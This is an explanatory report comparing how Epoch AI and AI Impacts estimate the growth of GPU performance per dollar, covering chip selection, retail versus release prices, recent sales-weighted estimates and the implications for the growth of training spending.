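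Even when both groups used 32-bit numbers, Epoch AI found much faster improvement than AI Impacts, partly because they followed different chips. AI Impacts tracked the cheapest performance on sale at any time, while Epoch AI fitted a line through all 470 GPU models. When Epoch AI kept only the best chip for the money in each month, its doubling time rose from 2.46 to 2.95 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI models, but Epoch AI suspected this was because researchers had started buying better chips.

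The choice of prices explains some of the remaining difference. AI Impacts took retail prices from Passmark, which appears to collect them from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. These prices rose in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners were buying GPUs, but AI Impacts found almost the same trend using only earlier years. Release prices gave a faster improvement, with a doubling every 3.8 years, or about 4.1 years if the data starts in 2011. AI Impacts preferred retail prices because they are closer to what people paid, but it didn't know how well they matched bulk-order prices. An older AI Impacts estimate, with data up to early 2017, gave a doubling time of 3.7 years.

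Epoch AI's comparison lists AI Impacts' 32-bit doubling time as 4.4 years, but AI Impacts' own page gives a retail figure of 5.1 years and a release figure of 3.8. That page is therefore the better source for AI Impacts' results.

Epoch AI most recently estimated that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the total spent on them, after adjusting for inflation. To compare number formats, it multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's measured performance.

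Twelve quarters is a short period for a trend, and the improvement wasn't steady. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. A longer comparison supports the 49% rate. Nvidia's GB300, first sold in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years.

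The estimate is weighted by sales, so it can change even if no chip gets better or cheaper. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their suppliers. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears to offer more than three times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB200. If Google's share of spending rose, the average would rise too. An earlier Epoch AI analysis priced each GPU at an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server, so its results aren't directly comparable with the new ones.

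Even at the latest rate, cheaper computing power accounts for only a small part of the growth in training compute. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.49, spending has to grow by a factor of about 3.4. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year.
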